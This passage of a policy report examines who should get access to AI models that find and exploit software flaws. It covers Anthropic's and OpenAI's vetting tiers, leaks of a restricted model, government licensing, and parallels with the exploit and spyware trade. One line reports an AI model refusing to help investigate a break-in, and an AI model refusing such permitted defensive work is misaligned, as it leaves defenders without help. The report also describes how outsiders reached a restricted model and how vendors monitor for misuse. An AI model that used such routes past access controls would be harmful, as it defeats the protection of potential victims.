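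*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group, who were not approved users, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

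David Lindner, a security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He added that every new member made a leak more likely. His reasoning favours a small group over a large one, but it also suggests that even 50 organisations are too many to keep a secret for long. Lindner concluded that China must already have the model, which is a guess. The known breach came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a shorter customer list would not have prevented it.

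### Who gains from being chosen

Critics objected to both the length of the list and who was on it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors as well as make their code safer. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

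Anthropic can answer part of this. It gave the model to Google, a competitor in AI, so it was not only favouring its allies. Its test of how many people an attack could affect is also a reasonable way to rank applicants. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* noted that Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot check how it applied the test. The public list in April was also incomplete. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named, although a source told Reuters that Bank of America had been a member from the start.

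Some critics think no company should make these choices, however fairly it makes them. In an essay summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the security experts Bruce Schneier and David Lie oppose unilateral private control over AI that affects security and safety. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* warns that a badly designed Glasswing could become a cartel, with competitors begging for licences that Anthropic has reasons to withhold. It proposes an industry body with its own board and funding, and cites the safety organisation that every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but by October the company was still running the programme, with the American government helping to review the most sensitive applications.

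### Mostly American beneficiaries

All twelve launch organisations are headquartered in the United States. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged European authorities to seek the technology, perhaps by asking Washington rather than Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing on the model in May, citing short notice, Banking Exchange reported.

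Europeans benefit when American companies patch software that Europeans use, and the June expansion met part of the complaint. *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India and South Korea among the countries with new members, along with NATO and the European Union. But these members got the model eight weeks after the first American companies, which was about a third of the head start if it was only going to last six months.

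### "Too dangerous to release" as an advertisement

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only if you are a chosen customer, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. In fact, Anthropic gave the $100 million to participants as credit rather than charging them for it. Altman also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and OpenAI was then preparing a restricted release of a similar model.

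The label does have marketing value, as people with nothing to sell have also noticed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, calls it "a great way to build buzz". He still thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of Linux and other projects had begun receiving many good AI-written bug reports before the launch.

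Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure skill at building exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. The surge of discoveries at other organisations may partly reflect higher spending on the search.

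This strengthens the case for restriction. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, and models already on sale did that well. The restricted model's large gain was in building exploits, which attackers need more. Defenders outside Glasswing therefore lost less than the publicity implied, though they missed some benefits, such as fewer false alarms.

### Two sellers with similar rules

By autumn the two companies' policies looked much more alike than they had in April. OpenAI too argued for giving defenders a head start when it introduced its two Daybreak tiers, saying they had a "narrowing window to prepare". In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier.

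Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets independent researchers apply for the lowest tier, which partly answers the complaint about handpicked partners. The highest tier is still open only to organisations, and Anthropic and the American government jointly review every new applicant.

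## The case for requiring government permission, or for no sale at all

By October the American government was helping Anthropic decide who could use its strongest cyber model. Some people want the law to require government permission for every such model. Others think no company should sell certain hacking capabilities to anyone. Both groups distrust the sellers, but only those who want a permission system expect officials to judge well. The campaign against selling spyware grew partly out of cases in which officials let abusive buyers have it.

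### Harm to people outside the sale

If the buyer of a cyber model misuses it or lets it leak, most of the damage falls on hospitals, banks and households that had no say in the sale. As an invented example, suppose a contract brings in $10 million and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that costs other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $20 million, twice the revenue, but the sale still looks profitable to a company that won't have to pay for the damage.

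A company may act carefully anyway, as Anthropic did in April. CEPA's *What's the best way to defend against AI hacking* describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" because it set the terms on which others could use Mythos Preview. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from the same month, accepts that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable. But no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone. The next developer might do that or publish the weights, which nobody could then take back. The essay argues that regulators should be able to test a model before its release and withhold it if the risk is unacceptable.

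Supporters also argue that sellers have a financial reason to approve a sale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says companies too often put their "bottom line" ahead of public safety. It would have the government define hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear facilities, and place federal examiners inside the companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as a case where Congress left technology companies "to regulate themselves". The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards.

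Companies do not always put profit first. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI slowed Astra, and both presumably gave up revenue. But these decisions were voluntary, and a less careful competitor could have taken the customers they turned away. Making sellers pay for damage from attacks that use their models would also change their incentives, but this is hard to do when investigators cannot tell which model an attacker used, and paying afterward does not undo an attack on a power grid.

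### What governments know about buyers

A seller can check a customer's identity documents and watch what the customer asks the model to do, but an intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking security firm works for a hostile government. OpenAI accepts a version of this point. Its June blueprint for federal law lists access to classified intelligence among the things "no private company can replicate", and says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (reprinted with a critical commentary in Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

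OpenAI was writing about government's role in testing models, but secret intelligence seems at least as useful for judging customers. Khan doubts that officials could use it soon. They would need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies, which do not yet exist in usable form, and the developers still have most of the technical staff. Secret evidence also raises a fairness problem, since rejected applicants cannot answer accusations they are not allowed to see.

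### Permission for the model or for the customer

Most proposals would have the government approve models rather than customers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of several bills in Congress, would require approval before release.

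Approving a model doesn't settle who may buy it. Just Security would involve the regulator only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available, so a cyber model sold to 200 selected companies might never need approval. Licensing each customer, as governments do for weapons exports, would more directly address the complaint about private gatekeepers. But no agency could closely investigate the hundreds of thousands of users Anthropic eventually expects. Officials would probably have to review only the riskiest ones, or approve the seller's procedure for checking customers and inspect how well it works.

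### Developers who accept a power to block

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the government to play a larger role but disagree about how much power it should have. OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before release. Khan points out that the evaluator could not block the model, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect.

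Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would go further and let the government "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

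Two days after Anthropic published this plan, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign users of its newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company obeyed but said the order met none of these conditions. A developer can support regulation in general and still dispute every actual decision, so its support is worth more if it also agrees in advance on what evidence would justify a block.

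Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. The size thresholds partly answer this by exempting small companies, but a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it became large enough to compete with the leaders. Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's plan.

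### Favouritism and secrecy

A government that can refuse permission can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the White House began screening models soon after a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and warns that safety measures can also serve as political leverage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, suspect that good relations with the government might matter at least as much as safety in passing an arbitrary review.

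They also warn that if officials act only on the risks they hear about, a developer that reports a dangerous ability may be stopped from selling its product while one that keeps quiet goes on selling. Companies would then tell the government less, and officials would lose the early warning they need to prepare defences.

Supporters of requiring permission reply that these faults come from improvised decisions and that clear rules could reduce them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process in which officials reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other models, assess how much harm it allows and choose a proportionate response. The Senate negotiators' September draft would have let companies challenge a block in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

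American practice has been far less open than these answers assume. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without published criteria, it is hard to tell an honest refusal from a political one.

### Governments that want the exploits for themselves

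The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. This supports the claim that the model is a national offensive capability, but it also gives the government a conflict of interest, because it would be issuing permission for a product it uses itself.

An agency that breaks into foreign computers needs unfixed flaws. Any new defender with a strong cyber model might find and fix one, so the agency has a reason to want fewer customers for such models. It may also want the computing power for itself, which was one reported reason the White House objected to wider Mythos access in April. The stated fear of misuse may still have been sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

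Spyware, software that secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer, shows how governments can behave when they both regulate a product and buy it. Statewatch's *Spyware culture of impunity must be countered* quotes a draft report from a European Parliament committee, which found that member states had cited national security to justify using spyware and keeping "absolute secrecy" about it. Amnesty International (2022) says that too many states had allowed exports to governments known to use such tools against activists, journalists and lawyers.

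The conflict would remain if companies made the decisions alone, because intelligence agencies could still be their customers and pressure them privately. A legislature could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to a civilian body with no hacking operations of its own. In America, that body could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. But the president's executive order in June divided the testing among several agencies, including the NSA, and did not give the center the main role.

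### Defenders in other countries

National permission systems tend to favour a country's own citizens, even though software flaws affect everyone who runs the program. The June order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. Alex Stamos, who had supported Glasswing's restricted start, argued against the order in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* called it "dangerous" to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly.

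R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues, as OpenAI does, that attackers will not wait. The Stimson Center expects countries that fear a sudden cut-off to turn to Chinese models. If many did, American officials would lose influence over the customers they had meant to control.

A permission system could avoid much of this by approving allied defenders in advance and exempting a company's own staff. The objection therefore applies more strongly to blanket bans on foreigners than to licensing in general. But a hospital in Kenya or Brazil would still depend on officials who do not answer to its patients and have little reason to hurry.

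### The spyware moratorium as a model for no sale

The clearest precedent for keeping some capabilities off the market is the campaign against commercial spyware. Amnesty International recounts that in 2019 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, called for an immediate halt to the sale, export and use of commercial surveillance tools until governments had set up human rights safeguards. UN News' *Spyware* reports that a group of UN-appointed experts repeated the call in August 2021, after the revelations about NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. They warned against letting the industry operate as "a human rights-free zone".

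Amnesty International's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* was signed by 156 organisations and 26 experts. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, presented the group's petition the following year. According to Amnesty's *More than 100,000 people urge UN states to end spyware crisis* (2022), she told governments to "stop using, and stop tolerating, spyware as a tool of repression" and to support a moratorium on exports until they did.

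The campaigners asked for a pause until safeguards existed, not a permanent ban. Most of their calls also covered use by governments, so a rule that stopped companies selling cyber models to businesses but let intelligence agencies keep using them would meet only part of what they wanted.

Their reasoning applies only partly to cyber models. Both products can break into the devices of people who never agreed to it, and both require the public to trust a private company's choice of customers. But a pause in selling cyber models would take a repair tool away from thousands of legitimate users, while a pause in spyware sales would hardly harm defenders, because nobody repairs software with Pegasus. The spyware campaign is more useful as a warning to supporters of licensing, because it began when many governments could already refuse exports but often did not.

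### Keeping the weights private

Other authors would allow companies to sell access to strong models but not to publish the weights. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in live capture-the-flag competitions, and it finished 25th of 368 teams in one of the year's hardest events. They recommended restricting open-weight releases because these "irreversibly transfer advanced capabilities to adversaries". They also noted that AI still needed human guidance to carry out a full attack. Five months later, Mythos Preview completed a simulated network intrusion on its own in some attempts, which makes their concern more pressing.

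A licensing system might lead to the same restriction without an explicit ban. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that officials approve closed models partly because of their safeguards, but attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so few strong open-weight models might ever be approved.

The Stimson Center opposes restricting open models, arguing that outside researchers can examine them for problems and poorer countries can adapt them cheaply to their own needs. It also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. An American restriction would not bind Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models. Hugging Face's experience in July also counts against a restriction, because its staff used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after Claude had refused to help.

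None of these authors or campaigners calls for a full ban on selling cyber models. The plan by Zhuo and colleagues comes closest. It would confine attacking agents to isolated test networks and release only the repair tools. Under a full ban, developers and probably governments would still have the models, while everyone else would wait for a rival or an open-weight copy.

### The disagreements of fact

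All these positions, from sale to every verified defender to no sale at all, depend on disputed facts. OpenAI's policy works only if sellers can tell honest buyers from dangerous ones, and selling a general model to the public works only if its built-in controls withstand attempts to break them. Withholding a model makes sense only if it gives defenders time to make repairs and does more good than letting them use the model would. A delay of a few weeks would achieve little, but two years might allow a great deal of repair. A permission system also needs governments that can license well, without favouring their friends or protecting flaws they want to exploit themselves.

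## Can sellers keep exploits from bad buyers? The record of the exploit and spyware trade

Companies sold exploits to selected customers long before AI models could write them. Many of those companies promised, as AI companies do now, that only legitimate customers would get the product. Their record is the best evidence on whether a seller can keep a dangerous tool from the wrong people, but it is lopsided because the public mostly learns of the cases that ended in a leak, a lawsuit or a prosecution.

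### How an exploit changes hands

A researcher who finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, or sell it. Many sellers go through a broker, who finds the buyer and keeps the researcher's name secret. 9to5Mac reports that brokers claim to resell mostly to government agencies and contractors, which want the tools to track or spy on criminals. Spyware companies also buy exploits and build them into products that police can use without in-house experts. Brokers don't tell the software's maker about the flaw, as ForkLog notes, because a patch would stop the customer's exploit from working.

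The most detailed public record of such deals is the email of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, which someone stole and published in 2015. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* (2015) reviews the messages and finds mostly ordinary purchasing. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold the company exploits for Flash, then a very common browser add-on, for around $40,000 each. Hacking Team had three days to test the first one. It then paid about half the price at once and the rest over the next two months, on condition that Flash's maker, Adobe, did not patch the flaw in the meantime. When Adobe patched one within a month of the sale, Toropov supplied a free replacement.

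Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale. Tsyrklevich infers that Toropov often resold the exploits he did not sell exclusively. Even an exclusive buyer has to trust the seller not to sell the same exploit again. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) warns researchers that they will not know how a broker's customer uses their work. The secrecy of these sales keeps the exploits working, but it also means outsiders can rarely check a seller's promises about its customers.

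### What buyers offer

Some brokers publish price lists to attract researchers. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* reports that Zerodium was among the first to do so, and describes how prices rose as phones became harder to break into. Paganini (2019) reported that Zerodium was offering more for attacks on Android phones than on iPhones for the first time, and SecurityWeek covered the much higher Russian offer of 2023. The highest prices are usually for "zero-click" attacks, which take over a phone without its owner tapping anything.

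| Date | Buyer | Highest offers for phone exploits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million (iPhone) | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $3 million (iPhone) | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million (Android), $2 million (iPhone) | Paganini |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million (either) | SecurityWeek |
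| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million (iPhone), $5 million (Android) | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20 million (any smartphone) | *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* |

TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that Crowdfense still listed its 2024 prices in early 2026. Researchers who want a flaw fixed usually earn much less than those prices. SecurityWeek reports that the organisers of Pwn2Own Ireland 2026, a contest that passes the flaws on to manufacturers, paid $1.2 million in total for exploits against phones, printers, smart speakers and other products.

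The published prices are offers, and a broker may advertise a high price that it rarely pays. A later criminal case revealed that in December 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero signed a contract for a single stolen tool at $2 million, a tenth of the maximum it had advertised that year. That is still enough to tempt people with access to such tools.

AI may bring these prices down. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a trade unsettled by stories of a glut of AI-generated vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Linux exercise cost roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. In 2013, a broker asked Hacking Team for $95,000 for a Windows exploit of the same general kind, which gives someone already on the machine greater privileges. The comparison is rough because it sets a production cost against a selling price for a different system a decade earlier. But if exploits become this cheap to make,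 an account with access to a strong cyber model will be the most valuable thing to steal or resell, because it can keep producing them.

### Approved customers who misuse the product

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, the spyware that prompted the calls for a moratorium in 2021. NSO's standard position is that only vetted government customers use Pegasus, and only for lawful intelligence work, according to Daily Security Review's *WhatsApp Files Contempt Motion Over New NSO Group Spyware Activity*. In 2019 WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO after attackers used a zero-day in WhatsApp to deliver spyware to about 1,400 of its users.

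Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, SecurityWeek reports. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the total to about $4 million because NSO's behaviour fell short of the "particularly egregious" standard that the jury's figure required (Chapman, 2025, *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp*). She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users, although NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. NSO has appealed against the liability finding, the damages and the ban.

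The judgment is weaker evidence about vetting than its fame suggests. WhatsApp claimed that NSO had broken computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, and it could win without showing that any customer had wrongly passed NSO's checks. The evidence of misuse comes mainly from human rights groups such as Amnesty International. The customers they complained about really were governments, so checking their identities would have found nothing wrong.

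Hacking Team had the same problem, and bad publicity did not correct it. In late 2012 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Hacking Team's software was being used to help repress activists in the United Arab Emirates. More such reports followed, but Tsyrklevich found that they did little harm to the company's relationships with its suppliers and even brought it new customers by making it better known.

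An approved customer can misuse an AI model too, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can see what the customer asks for and close the account. A spyware company, by contrast, may learn about an abuse only when a laboratory examines a victim's phone. To stop misuse this way, the AI company has to tell an attack from an authorised test, even though the requests may be identical, and be willing to cut off a customer that pays well or has political power. Some approved customers attack other people's computers as part of their job, as the National Security Agency reportedly does with Mythos, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to let a private company see its targets.

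### Buyers who pass it on

Netragard, an American broker, said that its exploit programme was only for buyers based in the United States. Hacking Team was Italian, so it bought through its American representative, CICOM USA. Netragard knew about this arrangement and agreed to it. In March 2015 Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, wrote to Hacking Team that Netragard had been "quietly changing our internal customer policies" and was comfortable selling to the company directly. After the Hacking Team leak, he said he had shut the programme down, but he later restarted it.

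Netragard's rule applied to the first buyer, not to Hacking Team's customers, who would eventually use the exploit. Netragard also made an exception to the rule when a good customer wanted one, and outsiders learned of this only because someone stole the emails.

The same emails contain some evidence that refusing customers works. Many established exploit sellers dealt only with governments and would not sell to Hacking Team. VUPEN, a large exploit company that did sell to it, kept its iPhone exploits for certain other customers. Hacking Team had to rely on small, little-known suppliers, and Tsyrklevich thinks this left it seriously short of exploits. The refusals slowed Hacking Team's purchases and made its products worse, although it could still buy exploits.

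An AI company's customers cannot resell a model if they never receive a copy, but they can still share their login, pass other people's requests through their account, or sell the exploits that the model writes. A front company like CICOM, with a real American address and genuine papers, could pass an identity check and then do any of these things. The AI company may notice if one account suddenly starts working for several people on unrelated targets. But once a customer has downloaded an exploit, the company has no more control over it than Netragard had over what it sold.

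### Insiders who steal it

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sold its exploits only to the United States and a few close allies, and it kept the code on a network with no internet connection. Peter Williams, who became its general manager, still copied the code onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He removed anything that identified him or his employer and sold the code to Operation Zero, which advertises that it supplies the Russian government.

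The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams stole eight components over three years and cost his employer $35 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that he made the sales under the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each tool. The contracts usually paid him once the buyer had confirmed that the tool worked, and paid more if it kept working. They promised him over $4 million in total, and he received at least $1.3 million.

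Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. The company fired one of his subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while the man took the blame. Williams signed another contract with Operation Zero in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison, and in May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to his former employers. His lawyer had argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that Williams had picked those he thought least likely to cause harm.

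Williams could not control where his code went after he sold it. He once noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he kept selling. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* reports that the American government found Operation Zero had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The government sanctioned both Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions, apparently the same broker that had offered $20 million for a smartphone exploit the year before.

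No check on customers would have prevented this theft, and AI companies face the same danger from their own staff. An employee who copies a model's weights gives the buyer a permanent copy that the company can't monitor or shut off. An employee or contractor who only lets outsiders use the model does less lasting damage, because the company can end their access when it finds out. This seems to be how a private chat group reached Mythos Preview in April. At Trenchant, the thief was supervising the investigation into the theft. A company can avoid that by having outsiders investigate. It can also require two people to approve any copying of the weights.

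### Products that leak

The thieves who published Hacking Team's email also published its working exploits, including two of Toropov's for Flash flaws that Adobe did not know about. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reports that criminals soon added one of the leaked zero-days to exploit kits, ready-made packages for attacking visitors to websites. Adobe published a patch, but people who were slow to install it were exposed to far more attackers than before. eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* cites research that the use of an exploit can rise as much as 100,000-fold after it becomes public.

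The American company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike to professional testers, who use it to imitate an intruder in a client's network. Criminals made "cracked" copies, mostly of older versions, that run without a licence. They used one in a 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service that Microsoft says took over more than 80% of its computer systems. Over two years, attackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

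Fortra, Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations then won a court order that let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which could take the criminals' servers offline. In a related police operation that ended in July 2024, investigators flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and providers took down 593 of them, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies that it observed fell by 80% over two years. The campaign is the clearest success in the history of the trade, but it took years of work by several companies and police forces, and it came after the Irish attack. Nobody could delete the copies that criminals already had, so the campaign mostly made them harder to use.

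This kind of leak is hardly a risk for an AI model that runs on the seller's computers, because customers receive no program to crack. The nearest equivalent is a stolen password, which the company can cancel within minutes of noticing the theft. An open-weight model is more like Cobalt Strike, but users don't need to crack it.

The risk of the other leak, of a store of unfixed flaws, applies fully to AI systems that can hack. AI companies and their customers now hold long lists of flaws that a model has found and nobody has patched. Somebody who stole such a list would have something much like the Hacking Team archive, possibly with many more flaws, and switching off the model would not stop the thief from using them.

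### Attackers who copy what others use

An exploit has to reach the target's device to work, so whoever is watching that device may be able to capture it. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes attacks between November 2023 and July 2024 in which hackers broke into Mongolian government websites and used them to attack visitors' phones. Google linked the attacks, with moderate confidence, to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Google's security researchers found that the exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that the spyware companies NSO and Intellexa had used earlier. The hackers may have captured those earlier exploits from a targeted device.

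The flaws already had patches by then, so the attacks worked only on devices that their owners had not updated. Duo's *APT29 Watering Hole Attacks Used Spyware Exploits* notes that the researchers did not know how the group got the exploits. It could have captured them in use, bought them or stolen them. The title of Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* suggests theft. The case shows that vendors' exploits reached a hostile government but gives little indication of which precaution failed.

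Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks an iPhone exploit kit of that name, with 23 exploits, through three sets of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

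Google's researchers do not know how the kit spread, but they suspect an active market in "second hand" exploits. The exploits came with extensive notes in native English, which fits resale better than copying after use, because someone who had only captured the attack code from a phone might not have had the notes. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). If they are right, a tool made by a company that sold only to allied governments ended up with ordinary thieves.

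The victim of an attack may capture an exploit that an AI model wrote, but cannot rebuild the model from it. Anyone who copies captured exploits therefore gains only one attack at a time, and a patch can stop each one. A rival developer with an account could learn more through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. This usually takes a very large number of requests, which the seller can look for.

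### What would show whether vetting works

These cases show that vetting can fail, but not how often. Trenchant's other employees apparently kept its secrets, and sellers do not publish lists of the customers they have turned away. To judge the AI companies' checks, outsiders would need independently audited figures. The most useful would be how many applicants a company refused and why, how many approved accounts it later closed, and how long the users of those accounts had been misusing the model before the company noticed.

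A seller's refusal rate alone says little about how well it screens buyers, because a company that refuses 2% of applicants may have careless checks or very respectable applicants. An auditor could find out which by submitting applications from invented front companies. If the seller approved 10 out of 50, its checks would be missing a fifth of that kind of applicant. This would have been a good test of Netragard's rule about American buyers.

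The number of closed accounts is similarly ambiguous, since it rises both when more customers misbehave and when the company gets better at catching them. Attacks that police or security firms independently trace to the model would provide a comparison. Suppose they traced 20 attacks to approved accounts, and the company had closed 15 of those accounts before anyone told it about the attacks. That would suggest its monitoring catches most of the misuse that investigators can trace. If it had closed only two, its monitoring would look poor, however many accounts it had closed in total.

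The hardest part may be getting companies to reveal enough evidence. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court for targeting WhatsApp users again. Its evidence was a statement by one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associates with NSO. WhatsApp withheld the details of how he found them because they could help spyware companies avoid detection. In October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing similar secrets.

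An AI company can't publish exactly how it spots bad customers without teaching them how to hide, but if it publishes nothing, it is asking for the same trust that NSO asked for. An auditor could avoid most of this problem by examining the methods and individual cases in confidence and publishing the totals.

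## How AI companies check and watch the buyers of cyber models

Exploit brokers keep most of their dealings secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of what they ask of people who want their cyber models. Outsiders can therefore at least look for weak points in the rules. Google also limits early access, and in September 2026 it gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three since October. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company ran two separate schemes, Project Glasswing for Mythos and an older verification programme for other security professionals. OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models for the upper tier, while Anthropic offers every tier the same models, including Mythos, and loosens the cybersecurity safeguards further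 at each higher tier. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on for everyone in the programme.

| Tier | Who may apply | Intended work | Security the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Hardware security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | Single sign-on, one company login that the employer controls |
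| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | A second proof of identity at login |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Stronger login checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections, staff background checks |
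| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | All of the Red Team requirements, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

### Applying as an individual

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers it. Before the identity check begins, OpenAI also requires a hardware security key, a small device that proves its holder is the one signing in. The key's secret never leaves the device, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. OpenAI doesn't accept similar credentials saved on a phone or in a password manager. It first set a deadline of 1 September for this rule and later gave existing users until 1 October.

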